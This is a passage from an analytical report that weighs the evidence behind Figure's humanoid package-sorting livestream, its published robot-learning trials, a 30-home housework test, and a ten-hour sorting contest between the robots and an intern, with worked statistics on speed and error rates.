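In four shorter videos of hand tests, the robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from an organiser, pushed 5 ml out of a syringe and picked small metal parts from a crowded box. Picking out the metal parts is the closest to the sorting job, because the parts overlap, hide one another and move when touched. Figure called the January results "early".

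In March, another household film, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, showed a robot wiping a table and collecting toys. In May, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* showed two robots making a bed together. Figure said it had taught these tasks by adding data, without changing the core algorithm, and had used the "same underlying approach" to teach the logistics work. It is unclear from that wording whether one trained network can do all the jobs or Figure trains a separate version for each. If the versions are separate, a sorting robot would need different software to load a dishwasher, although the hardware and training method would be the same.

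The two robots in the bedroom exchanged no messages and responded only to each other's movements. But Adcock said that a robot at the sorting belt signals for a replacement when its battery is low, so ordinary software probably managed the handovers alongside the trained policy.

### What Figure has not published

The biggest gap in what Figure has disclosed is the sorting policy's training data. The company hasn't said how many hours of demonstrations it used, how much of the data came from the belt in the livestream, or whether the same packages appeared in training. The data may also have included more than teleoperation. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned to navigate cluttered spaces from video filmed from people's point of view, but there is no indication of whether such video contributed to the sorting policy.

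The amount of demonstration data the sorting policy needed affects the cost of moving the robots to a new task or site. According to TBPN Digest, Adcock has said that data has replaced network design as the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot, and that Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026. If the policy needed only a few dozen hours of demonstrations, a new customer could be ready within weeks, but if it needed thousands, each new site would be a large project.

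Figure also didn't publish an error rate for the livestream. Humanoid Guide reported that an observer had seen packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot knocked off the conveyor, but these sightings aren't enough to calculate a rate. The accuracy figures from June 2025 are for the older robot and an earlier policy, so they don't measure accuracy on the livestream.

It is also unclear which parts of the 2025 system were still in use. Figure describes Helix-02 as using touch and several cameras but doesn't mention the visual memory or the record of recent positions. Some form of memory probably remained, because Figure says the robot kept track of the dishwasher task over several minutes.

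It is also unclear whether Figure used "Sport Mode" in May 2026. This technique shortens each planned sequence of movements and plays it at the usual rate, so the robot moves faster than the people who taught it. If Figure did use it, some of the robots' speed came from the shortened sequences rather than from better technique. The company could then raise the speed further without new training, but only until the movements became too imprecise to pick up packages reliably.

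## Figure's own measured trials

The livestream showed how fast and how long the robots could work, but not which parts of the system made this possible. Figure has published better evidence on that question from trials in February 2025, June 2025 and September 2026. Most were controlled comparisons, in which engineers change only one part of a system and measure the difference. The two 2025 studies tested earlier robots and policies on the package task. The 2026 trial used a newer version of Helix for housework and tested whether the robots could work in places they had never seen.

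### Better cameras and better demonstrations

In February 2025, Figure measured what it calls effective throughput. This is the robot's rate of handling packages, including time lost to resets, divided by the rate of the teleoperators who steered it in the demonstrations it learned from. A value of 1.1 means the robot works 10% faster than they did. Figure didn't give the teleoperators' speed, so outsiders can't convert these results into seconds per package. A value of 1 is probably below ordinary human speed, because people tend to work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands.

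The largest gain came from stereo vision, which uses two cameras to judge depth. Policies with it achieved 60% higher throughput than policies without it. The stereo policy also coped better with packages of different sizes, and it could handle flat envelopes even though it had not been trained on any.

Figure also compared policies trained on two sets of demonstrations. It had filtered slow, missed and failed attempts out of one set, which left a third less data, but the policy trained on it achieved 40% higher throughput. Figure said that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough for a skilful policy. If those eight hours were the smaller set, the larger one held about 12 hours.

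The reason for this gain is less certain. A network that imitates slow operators will be slow too, so leaving out the slow examples may explain much of it. More consistent examples may also have helped by giving the network fewer conflicting techniques to average. Figure said it had also worked with the operators to make their techniques more uniform, and that this brought significant improvements, but it gave no number.

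### Playing the movements faster

The policy produces short sequences of movements called action chunks. Each chunk has 200 joint targets per second of movement, and Sport Mode speeds up the robot by fitting the same movement into fewer targets.

Suppose a chunk moves the hand 14 millimetres in 25 milliseconds, with one target every 5 milliseconds. To shorten the movement by 20%, the software spaces five new targets evenly along the original 25 milliseconds, at 0, 6.25, 12.5, 18.75 and 25. The hand would originally have been at 2 millimetres after 5 milliseconds and at 5 millimetres after 10. The new target at 6.25 milliseconds is a quarter of the way between those positions, at 2.75 millimetres.

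| Time (milliseconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position (mm) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Shortened chunk (mm) | 0 | 2.75 | 7 | 11.25 | 14 | |

The hand follows the same path but arrives after 20 milliseconds, and the network needs no retraining. Figure found that the technique worked well up to a 50% speed-up, when the robot handled packages faster than its teachers had. Beyond that, throughput fell substantially because the movements became imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets.

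The meaning of "50%" is unclear here. In Figure's example, a 20% speed-up cuts the duration by 20%, as in the table, which makes the hand 25% faster. If Figure used the same convention throughout, a 50% speed-up halves the duration and doubles the speed. In the more usual sense, a 50% speed-up would make the robot one and a half times as fast.

Two physical effects may explain why there is a limit to how much faster the robot can replay an operator's motions. Acceleration rises with the square of the speed, so a hand that moves 25% faster needs 56% more acceleration, and one that moves twice as fast needs four times as much. Also, the conveyor and falling bags don't speed up with the arm, so a flick that an operator timed well may come too early when the robot replays it faster.

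Figure also trained a policy on one robot's data and tried it on several others. The robots' cameras and joints differ slightly, so a separate network estimated the position of each robot's hands from its own camera images, which let the robot correct for the differences. Figure reported comparable performance on all the robots but gave no numbers. The livestream later provided stronger evidence that Figure's robots are interchangeable, because at least five took part and the average pace barely changed.

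### From 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations

By June 2025 the robot was handling soft bags and padded envelopes as well as boxes. Figure now measured the handling time per package and the barcode success rate, the share of packages placed so that the scanner can read the label. To test the effect of more data, Figure trained the same network on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations. Between 10 and 60 hours, handling time fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and barcode success rose from 88.2% to 94.4%.

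A faster robot handles more packages, so it can make more errors per hour even if its success rate improves. The table converts Figure's results into hourly numbers. Its last row is for a larger network, also trained on 60 hours of data.

| Policy | Seconds per package | Barcode success | Packages per hour | Badly placed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of data | 6.84 | 88.2% | 526 | 62 |
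| 60 hours of data | 4.31 | 94.4% | 835 | 47 |
| 60 hours, larger network | 4.05 | above 92% | 889 | up to 71 |

With 60 hours of training data, the robot handled 59% more packages than with 10 hours and placed fewer of them badly. Figure concluded that more data would improve the policy further.

The trend also allows a rough guess at how much data the livestream policy needed, which Figure has not disclosed. Going from 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations cut the handling time by about 16% for each doubling. If that rate had continued, the policy would have reached the livestream's 2.89 seconds with around 280 hours. It would have needed more if the gains shrank as the data grew, but the Figure 03's faster joints and Sport Mode would have reduced the amount.

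### Memory, history and touch

Figure also tested three additions to the policy, all with the same 60 hours of data. It started with a basic version that had one camera view and added them in stages, so the earlier results show how the robot performed without the later additions.

The basic version misjudged where to grasp and often stood still for long periods. Stereo vision fixed the grasps but not the pauses. Figure attributes the pauses to the network having no information about how long it had been in the same state. An operator might hold still for a moment before picking up a package, and the scene looks the same throughout. If the network receives only the current scene, nothing in its input indicates when to start moving.

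Longer action chunks could have carried the robot through a pause, but they would have slowed its reactions. Figure instead added the vision memory, which cut handling time by another half second because the robot no longer turned bags it had already turned.

Figure then added force feedback and state history, which is a record of the robot's recent positions. The history gave the policy information about elapsed time, which ended the stalling. Without force feedback, the robot gripped rigid boxes less well and was more likely to push itself off balance. Together, the two additions brought barcode success to 94%. Figure describes this improvement as a single step, so it is hard to say how much each addition contributed.

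Figure's last change made the part of the network that produces the movements 50% larger. This cut the handling time to 4.05 seconds, with accuracy "above 92%". The summary at the top of the same announcement pairs 4.05 seconds with a barcode success rate of about 95%, but in the detailed results the best speed and the best accuracy came from different models.

The faster model may not be better for a parcel centre. At 92% accuracy, it would place about 29 more readable packages per hour than the slower model, but also 24 more unreadable ones. If a person needed 30 seconds to deal with each unreadable package, the extra errors would take 12 minutes, while the same person could place 29 packages by hand in about a minute and a half.

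This assumes the difference in accuracy is real, but Figure's account doesn't give the number of packages each model handled. With 200 packages, a measured rate of 94.4% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the two models might be equally accurate. With 2,000 packages, the margin would be about one point, and the difference would probably be real.

The summary also compares the June results with those of the first version in February, when the robot took about 5 seconds per package and had a barcode success rate of about 70%. The comparison was not controlled, because the training data, the network and the packages had all changed. It probably understates the progress, because the June packages were harder.

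### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The 2025 studies did not test whether a policy works at an unfamiliar belt. Figure tested something similar in September 2026 with Helix 2.5, the successor to the system in the livestream. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do housework there "without any new training", as Adcock (2026) wrote on X.

Figure trained a network on Index, its collection of recorded human activity. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, according to Fox. Figure then used task data collected in other places to turn this network into three separate policies, for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. The robots had already learned each chore, but the home, the furniture and the objects were new to them. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes.

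Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, gives the scoring rules and the counts from Figure's chart. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, left the towels crumpled or messed up the bed. The robot succeeded only if it finished the whole task. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

| Task | Needed for success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
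|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | two pillows and both sides of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

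The policies in the "Without Index" column had the same design and task data, but they started from random values instead of from the network trained on Index. Figure's text gives their overall success rate as 9%, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. The difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the tests were blind. This normally means that the scorers don't know which policy is controlling the robot, which matters for judgments such as whether a duvet is flat.

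Training on Index therefore clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of early training. Helix-02 started from a network already trained on images and text, as Wallstreetcn notes, while the policies without Index started with no prior training. A fairer comparison would have included a policy that started from an image-and-text network and then received the same task data.

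The Index data may have already included examples of the three tasks. Figure said that none of them made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used in training. But Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be more than 950 hours. The network may have been trained on far more towel folding than the June 2025 sorting policy was on package handling, although the recordings showed people rather than robots. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the task data, but Park does not mention a similar check on Index.

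### What the 56% means

Requiring a robot to finish the whole task makes the toy result look worse than it is. If each toy had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would imply about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% per towel and about 90% for each of the four parts of making a bed. By this measure, the robots did best with toys and scored lowest on that task only because there were so many of them.

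The sorting results would look similar under the same rule. A robot with a barcode success rate of 94.4% would place 14 packages in a row correctly only 45% of the time. The choice of unit should depend on the consequences of a mistake. One unreadable package does not affect the packages around it, so a rate per package suits a parcel centre. Someone who comes home to one toy on the floor may also consider the job nearly done, but a robot that needs help halfway through making a bed has not saved its owner much work.

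The time limits were generous. A robot had up to 12 minutes for four towels, and in a demonstration video it took more than five, according to 智东西. The success rates therefore show little about whether the robots are fast enough to be useful. The robots used some of the time to correct themselves, for instance by stepping back after a failed grasp or walking round to the other side of the bed.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix-02 policy for the same task, trained on data from the place where the company tested it. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older policy's success rate with half as much task data, in 30 homes that were new to the robots. This is progress, as Figure said, but it also implies that Helix-02, the system in the livestream, often failed at a chore even in a place covered by its training data. If "matched" means a rate between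 40% and 67%, the polished household films from early 2026 probably showed tasks that the robot failed in a third or more of attempts.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes harsher conclusions from two competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots had failed nearly half the time, and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to work in new places. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, said the results proved that robots trained by imitation don't generalise at all. He thinks a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

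Zhao's objection is stronger. Few people would leave a robot alone with children or fragile objects if it failed at four tasks in ten. Ensslen's definition is too strict, since it would count a robot that succeeded 99% of the time in new homes as unable to generalise. The same task data produced 35 successes without Index and 237 with it, so something the network learned from human activity carried over to new homes.

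Sunday Robotics reported a much higher success rate, with its system folding clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's towel result, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. The number of items explains only part of the gap, because a robot that succeeds 99.1% of the time would fold four garments in a row in about 96% of attempts, compared with Figure's 62%. The rest could be due to the robots, the fabrics or how familiar the surroundings were.

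### Whether more human data would raise the success rate

Figure has told its critics that the success rate will rise as Index grows. To support this, it trained four models of the same size, each on twice as much Index data as the last. Each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting a robot's next movement on examples held back from training. Figure used the results from the first three models to forecast the fourth model's error before training it. The forecast missed by 0.54% of the total improvement across the four models.

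The forecast was for prediction error, not finished chores. A model can predict most movements more accurately and still drop the same towel, because a task may depend on a few difficult moments. Some independent evidence does link prediction error to task success. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view. Its prediction error also fell steadily as it was trained on more video, and lower error went with better performance on real robots. The study concerned skilled hand movements, so its findings may not fully apply to a robot that also has to walk around a bed.

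Even if the relationship holds, it doesn't indicate how much data Figure would need to go from 56% to 95%. A 95% success rate on the toy task would require about 99.6% success per toy, or one failure in roughly 270 toys instead of one in 16.

### Who ran the tests

Figure designed, ran and scored all of these trials itself. This is normal for a company's research, and the published failures make the 2026 results more credible than a highlight film. But Figure also chose the homes, and 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Rented homes prepared for filming may lack the pets, children and clutter of an ordinary household. Someone was also always ready to stop a trial that became unsafe.

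An outside tester could choose the homes without telling Figure in advance, or take a sorting robot to a parcel centre and use that day's packages. Even without an outside test, complete recordings would let others check the scoring. Adcock posted about four hours of video from the homes, but this can't be a full record at normal speed. If each of the 87 successful towel trials took five minutes, those alone would fill more than seven hours.

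## The ten-hour contest with a human

On 17 May 2026, the fifth day of the livestream, Figure had one of its interns compete against the robots for a ten-hour shift. "We got bored," Adcock wrote when he announced the contest. The intern, Aimé Gérard (called Aime in most reports), placed 12,924 packages and the robots placed 12,732, so he won by 192 packages, or 1.5%. The contest is the most direct evidence for the claim that Figure's robots work at human speed, because both sides did the same job for the same length of time.

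### Rules and result

Both sides placed packages barcode-down on the conveyor, the robots' usual task, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI's Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*. Figure streamed the contest live. Users of the betting site Polymarket wagered on the outcome, and many were confident the robots would win, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest*.

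Adcock gave the final rates as 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots, slightly faster than the robots' average over the 200 hours. Dividing ten hours (36,000 seconds) by each package total gives 2.786 and 2.828, so both rates cover the full ten hours, including Gérard's lunch. He must therefore have averaged less than 2.79 seconds per package while he was at the belt.

### Gérard's pace between breaks

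Gérard took meal breaks and paid rest breaks under California labour law, while the robots kept working. Reports of the contest don't give the total length of his breaks, but the law entitles a worker on a ten-hour shift to at least a 30-minute meal break and two ten-minute rest breaks, or 50 minutes in all. BeInCrypto refers to "meal breaks", so he may have had a second one, although Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* mentions only lunch.

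| Time away | Seconds per package while working | Packages per hour while working | Faster than the robots by |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.79 | 1,292 | 1.5% |
| 30 minutes (lunch only) | 2.65 | 1,360 | 7% |
| 50 minutes (lunch and two rests) | 2.55 | 1,410 | 11% |
| 80 minutes (two meals and two rests) | 2.41 | 1,491 | 17% |

Gérard's breaks most likely totaled fifty minutes, perhaps a few more with bathroom visits. If so, he was about 11% faster than the robots while he was working. The robots placed about 1,060 packages during his breaks, which offset most of the lead he gained by working faster. With one more ten-minute break, he would have placed about 235 fewer packages and lost.

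Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* assumes that a person handles 1,270 packages an hour, then subtracts 20% for breaks, fatigue and shift changes. That rate is close to Gérard's average for the whole shift. If it comes from the contest, it already reflects his breaks and any fatigue over the ten hours, so the deduction counts them twice.

The lead changed hands around the fifth hour. BeInCrypto reported that the robots went ahead after Gérard took a bathroom break, but lunch was probably the main reason. If he had taken one ten-minute rest and kept a steady pace of 2.55 seconds per package, he would have been about 450 packages ahead after five hours. The robots would have needed 21 minutes to catch up while he was away, which is long for a bathroom break but shorter than a meal break. California law generally requires the meal break to start before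 the end of the fifth hour. Digital Today's account of the robots' brief lead mentions both bathroom time and the legally required breaks.

After a 30-minute lunch, the human contestant would have been about 190 packages behind. He gained roughly 137 packages per hour worked, so he could have caught up in under an hour and a half. But ForkLog reported that he tired and slowed down, so his early lead may have been larger than this calculation suggests, and his recovery slower.

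### One person against a team of robots

Several robots took turns against the intern, though many headlines described a single robot losing. One robot's battery would not have lasted the ten hours. ForkLog reported that one robot replaced another after about an hour, and that the next change came more than three hours later. Humanoid Guide, drawing on a Yahoo article, said the robots changed places about every hour.

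ForkLog's timings fit four-hour turns if the first robot was already three hours into its turn when the contest began. Humanoid Guide's account fits the hourly changes Timm saw on the first day.

The rotation hardly matters when comparing speed, because an employer needs a certain number of packages per hour regardless of which robot places them, but it matters more when comparing endurance. Digital Today wrote that the F.03 can operate continuously "without shift changes", which is true of the team but not of any one robot.

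A parcel centre can also keep a station running by sending in another worker during a colleague's break. If someone equally fast had covered Gérard's 50 minutes of breaks, the human side would have placed about 14,100 packages and won by nearly 1,400, putting the robots about 10% behind. The original result is still relevant to a centre that leaves the station empty during breaks.

Gérard finished the shift with blisters on his fingers and pain in his left arm and lower back. "If I had done 30 more minutes, I would have quit," he said, according to Digital Today. He had been handling a package every 2.55 seconds, or more than 23 a minute. He probably could not have kept up that pace for five straight days, and ProPakistani cautions that a single ten-hour contest may not reflect a full working week.

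An experienced sorter would have tougher hands and a more efficient technique, and might hold the same pace with less pain. But most would have no opponent or audience, and so no reason to work that hard. Gérard's total is therefore a poor guide to what a person can do every day, and could be too high or too low.

When Adcock posted the scores on 18 May, he wrote that Gérard had said his left forearm was "basically broken", and added a laughing emoji. Live in the Future took this literally and reported a broken forearm in its headline. The same article places the contest before the endurance run, although the robots had already been sorting for four days.

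### Where the norm of three seconds comes from

Adcock's total of 9,600 packages for a person in eight hours, at three seconds each, leaves no time for breaks, so the three-second norm only makes sense as an average over a whole shift. At that rate a person would have placed 12,000 packages in ten hours, and the robots would have won by 732. Gérard beat the norm by about 7%, even with his breaks included.

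Adcock does not appear to have published any data supporting the norm. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from the US Postal Service, whose employees do a similar job when they feed its small-package machines. Its target is one package every four seconds at each station, or 900 an hour. In the 2019 fiscal year it fell 6% short, which works out to an average of about 846 an hour, or one every 4.3 seconds.

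A Chinese article published on 凤凰网 in August 2026, *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成*, also reports that skilled workers sort about 900 packages an hour in this kind of task. It cites no source, and a user of the platform uploaded it, so it adds little support for that figure.

| Who or what | Packages per hour | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Service, average per station in 2019 | about 846 | 4.3 |
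| Postal Service, target per station | 900 | 4.0 |
| Adcock's human norm | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Figure's robots in the contest | 1,273 | 2.83 |
| Gérard, whole shift | 1,292 | 2.79 |
| Gérard, without 50 minutes of breaks | about 1,410 | 2.55 |

The robots' rate was 50% higher than the Postal Service's average, but this doesn't mean they were 50% faster than postal workers. The average includes the idle stations that the auditors criticised. Employees also lose time when no packages arrive or the machine jams, as a robot at a postal station would.

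The contest avoids this problem because the person and the robots worked in similar conditions. It is better evidence than any of the industry rates of how fast each can sort when packages keep coming. The Postal Service's numbers are more useful for estimating how many packages a station handles in a year, whether a person or a robot works there.

"Human-level speed" fairly describes the robots' pace at this one task. They were faster than Adcock's norm and nearly level with Gérard over the shift, but clearly slower than he was between breaks. How they compare with a typical professional is unknown, because nobody has published a trial of experienced sorters doing the same job with a steady supply of packages.

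### No accuracy score for either side

Figure published how many packages each side placed but not how many had the barcode facing down, so the losing side may have placed more packages correctly. Humanoid Guide noted that the reports also left out how often someone had to intervene and how much the packages varied.

Because the margin was 1.5%, a small difference in accuracy could have reversed the result. If the robots placed 98% of their packages correctly and Gérard 96.5%, the robots would have won by five readable packages. If he managed 99% and they managed 95%, he would have won by about 700 readable packages. Both cases are plausible, since a tired person in a race may get careless and the older Figure 02 had reached only about 94% in the company's own tests.

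Adcock's figure of three seconds per package for humans and the 900 packages an hour reported in 凤凰网 also lack accuracy rates, although a worker can usually go faster by checking less. A useful benchmark would state both speed and accuracy, for instance 1,000 packages an hour with no more than one in a hundred unreadable.

The choice of contestant further limits what the result shows. Gérard was an intern at Figure, not a professional sorter. There is no sign that he held back, and his injuries suggest that he didn't. But he was only one person, and workers probably differ in speed by much more than 1.5%, so a different intern might have won or lost by a thousand packages.

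### "This is the last time a human will ever win"

Adcock made this prediction in the same post as the scores. Figure does not appear to have held a rematch since, so the prediction remains untested. Figure also decides whether to hold another contest, and without one no human can win.

Under the same rules, Figure's robots would need to be only 1.5% faster to beat Gérard's total. That is a small improvement for Figure, whose best reported time per package fell 30% in eleven months, from 4.05 seconds in June 2025 to 2.83 in the contest, although with a new robot as well as new software. To match his pace between breaks, the robots would need to cut their time by another 10%, which also looks achievable. Beating every human is harder, since the fastest professional sorter might be much faster than an intern on his first long shift.

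A robot without legs or a torso has already sorted parcels faster than Figure's. The Shenzhen company X Square Robot livestreamed the machine, which has two arms and simple grippers, on 12 August 2026. 陈 (2026) reported in *大小形状全随机！机器人挑战1小时分拣1248件，最终干了1816件！* that its target was 1,248 parcels in one hour. This was Figure's hourly average over its 200-hour run. The machine handled 1,816, or one every 1.98 seconds, with a success rate above 98% according to 凤凰网. The parcels were a random mix of boxes, soft bags and cylinders.

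That is 29% more per hour than Gérard's likely pace between breaks. After subtracting 2% for failures, the machine would have placed about 1,780 parcels. But the run lasted only one hour, and a person would also sort faster in a one-hour race than in a ten-hour one. The parcels were different too. Still, a person would have to sort much faster than Gérard showed he could to beat this machine, so Adcock's prediction may already be true of robots in general, though this one is not a humanoid and Figure didn't build it.

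Robots have also lost speed when they moved from a laboratory to a working line. The Chinese company Robot Era said its sorting robots handled 1,200 packages an hour in the laboratory but only 800 to 900 at first in real centres, according to 钛媒体's *星动纪元自研具身分拣机器人落地十余个物流中心，分拣峰值达1500件/小时*. A proportional drop would take Figure's robots from 1,273 an hour to about 850 to 950, close to what the Postal Service gets from a staffed station. Robot Era then collected data on experienced sorters' movements and improved its model, and by November 2026 it reported a peak of 1,500 an hour.

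The robots at China Post's Guangzhou centre can sort "up to" 1,200 parcels an hour, according to Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026). This is also a peak rate, so it can't be compared directly with Gérard's 1,292 an hour, which was an average over ten hours, including lunch. For a fair comparison, these companies would have to publish totals for whole shifts on real lines, along with the number of parcels a person had to put right.

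## What "zero failures" counted and what it proves

When Adcock reported "zero failures", he meant that the robots had never stopped supplying the belt, whatever happened to individual packages.

Some reports made the claim broader than that. heise online, for example, wrote of 200 hours "without a hardware problem". But if a faulty robot leaves for maintenance and another takes over, the swap doesn't count as a team failure, so Adcock's claim doesn't rule out a worn joint or a dead camera in one of the robots.

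### The betting market's two-minute rule

Figure does not appear to have published an exact rule for what would end the run. Polymarket users were betting on how long the robots would last, so they needed one. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, their rule was that a failure begins when the package counter doesn't rise for two minutes. A broken robot, a jammed chute and a slow handover would all count if they stopped the counter for that long. At their average pace, the robots would have sorted about 42 packages in that time.

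By this rule, the run seems to have failed. Trading on Struct ended with prices of 100% for a run of between 100 and 200 hours and zero for one of at least 200. Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026) shows that the implied chance of reaching 200 hours fell by 63 percentage points, to 1%, in the hour before 06:04 UTC on 18 May, about 109 hours into the run.

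Neither site records the cause. Such a sudden fall would fit a counter that had stopped for two minutes, but the counter could have stopped without a robot breaking down. It was about 11 p.m. in California on the day of the intern's contest, so Figure may have been rearranging the belt or the counter. Traders may also have noticed that the market was due to close at about hour 175, before the robots could reach 200. The market also held so little money, as Orrery warned, that small orders could move the price.

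There is better evidence for the first 100 hours. Traders with money at stake had a reason to look for any two-minute gap, and the market settled on the outcome that there were none, so every handover and reset in that period probably took less than two minutes. This is the closest thing to an outside check on Adcock's statement that there was "almost no downtime", although the traders may not have watched every hour.

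### Labels, drops and empty grasps

The errors that viewers reported fall into two groups. Some left a package in the wrong place or position, and others only cost time.

| What happened | Who reported it | Likely effect in a parcel centre |
|---|---|---|
| Label not facing down | Timm, Humanoid Guide, Pain | The scanner can't read the package, and someone has to turn it |
| Package dropped or knocked off the belt | Timm, Humanoid Guide, Pain, heise online | Someone has to pick it up |
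| Hand closed on nothing | Pain | A few lost seconds |
| Pause or hesitation | Pain | A few lost seconds, or more if a reset follows |

The robots' average pace already includes the lost seconds, but not the work of handling unreadable and fallen packages, which a customer would have to pay someone to do.

Boxes seem to have caused more of the label errors than bags did. Timm found the robots "almost perfect" at placing soft packages label down but saw many boxes with the label facing sideways. Messerschmidt (2026), in *Fwd*, a discussion on a hobbyists' mailing list, also reported several misplaced boxes, some of them cubes. Boxes are easier to grip than bags, but they may be harder to turn label down. One flip corrects a flat bag because it has only two sides to lie on, while a cube has six, and a quarter turn in the wrong direction still leaves the label on a side. If this explanation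 is right, a robot's error rate will depend heavily on a customer's mix of boxes and bags.

### Ayanna Howard's assessment

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, gave the most detailed assessment from an outside expert to Business Insider. According to Humanoid Guide, she called the run impressive because the robots appeared to have run for so long without a failure, but thought they looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work.

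She gave two reasons. The robots made visible mistakes, including leaving packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocking one off the conveyor. They were also doing only one small part of package sorting, while a real logistics centre requires a wider range of perception and handling, and the ability to deal with exceptions. AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), a summary of the same article, adds that she considered the robots still far from working fully autonomously in such a centre.

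Business Insider published the article on 15 May, about 40 hours into the run, so Howard was judging its early part. The remaining 160 hours strengthened the point that had impressed her but did little to resolve her objections, because the task and the belt stayed the same.

Her objection about accuracy is the weaker of the two. People also place packages badly, as the Postal Service's auditors found, so a few visible mistakes don't show that the robots make too many. Showing that would require the robots' error rate, and preferably one for human workers too. Her objection about scope is harder to answer, because even a perfect score on this belt would not show what a robot does with a torn bag or a jammed chute. "Science project" is a fair description of a test on a prepared belt at the company's headquarters, though it understates the performance of robots that nearly kept up with a person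 for ten hours.

### The goal of 90%

Adcock told Bloomberg that the company's goal was a 90% success rate "when packages flip for barcode scanning", according to The Star.

If the robots had achieved exactly 90% over the whole run, they would have misplaced about 25,000 of the 249,560 packages. That is 125 an hour, or one every 29 seconds. If a person needed 30 seconds to find and correct each one, the corrections would take 62 minutes for every hour the robots ran, which is slightly more than one person could do working full-time. At 99%, they would take about six minutes an hour.

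A goal of "reaching" 90% suggests that the robots were still below it. This is odd, because the older Figure 02 had already achieved 94% in the company's own trials in 2025. The livestream robots worked faster, which may have reduced their accuracy. Or the target may have covered only packages that arrived with the label in the wrong position. If half of all packages did, and the robots placed the rest correctly, a 90% success rate at flipping would mean 95% overall and about 12,500 misplaced packages. The Star only paraphrases the goal in half a sentence, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

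### What five minutes of watching can show

Karim Virani, in the same discussion as Messerschmidt, watched for five minutes and saw one error, a badly placed bag. At the average pace, the robots would have handled about 104 packages in that time, so the error rate he saw was roughly one in 100. Pain had the impression that one package in 100 flew off the belt, which is a similar rate, but he was describing only falls.

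A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automatically generating control policies for robots, uses a standard method, the Wilson interval. With k errors in n packages, an observed rate p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For one error in 104 packages, the interval for the error rate runs from 0.17% to 5.2%. Over the whole livestream, that would mean about 420 to 13,100 errors. A longer count would have narrowed the range considerably. The second and third rows of the table assume the observed error rate stayed the same.

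| Time watched | Packages | Errors seen | 95% interval for the error rate | Errors implied for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 104 | 1 | 0.17% to 5.2% | 420 to 13,100 |
| 50 minutes | 1,038 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 1,300 to 4,400 |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 10,381 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 2,000 to 2,900 |

Virani's sample was not small by the standards of robotics research. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests robot policies in simulation, used ten trials per task and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also calls for about 100 trials on real robots, to keep the margin of error within ten percentage points. Samples of that size suit research that compares a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time. A parcel centre needs to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, which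 by the usual formula takes about 2,300 packages at each rate, a number the robots handled in under two hours.

Virani's count seems to conflict with an error rate of 10%. At that rate he should have seen about ten errors, and the chance of seeing one or none is about one in 4,600. But this assumes that he noticed every error and that each package had the same independent chance of an error, and either assumption could be wrong. A viewer can easily miss a box with its label on the far side, and Messerschmidt, watching the same day, reported several misplaced boxes. Errors may also have come in clusters when the belt delivered a batch of boxes.

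The hobbyists also chose when to watch and what to mention. People are more likely to write about a package falling than about an uneventful stretch. It would be fairer to pick short stretches at random from all 200 hours and have two people score each one independently.

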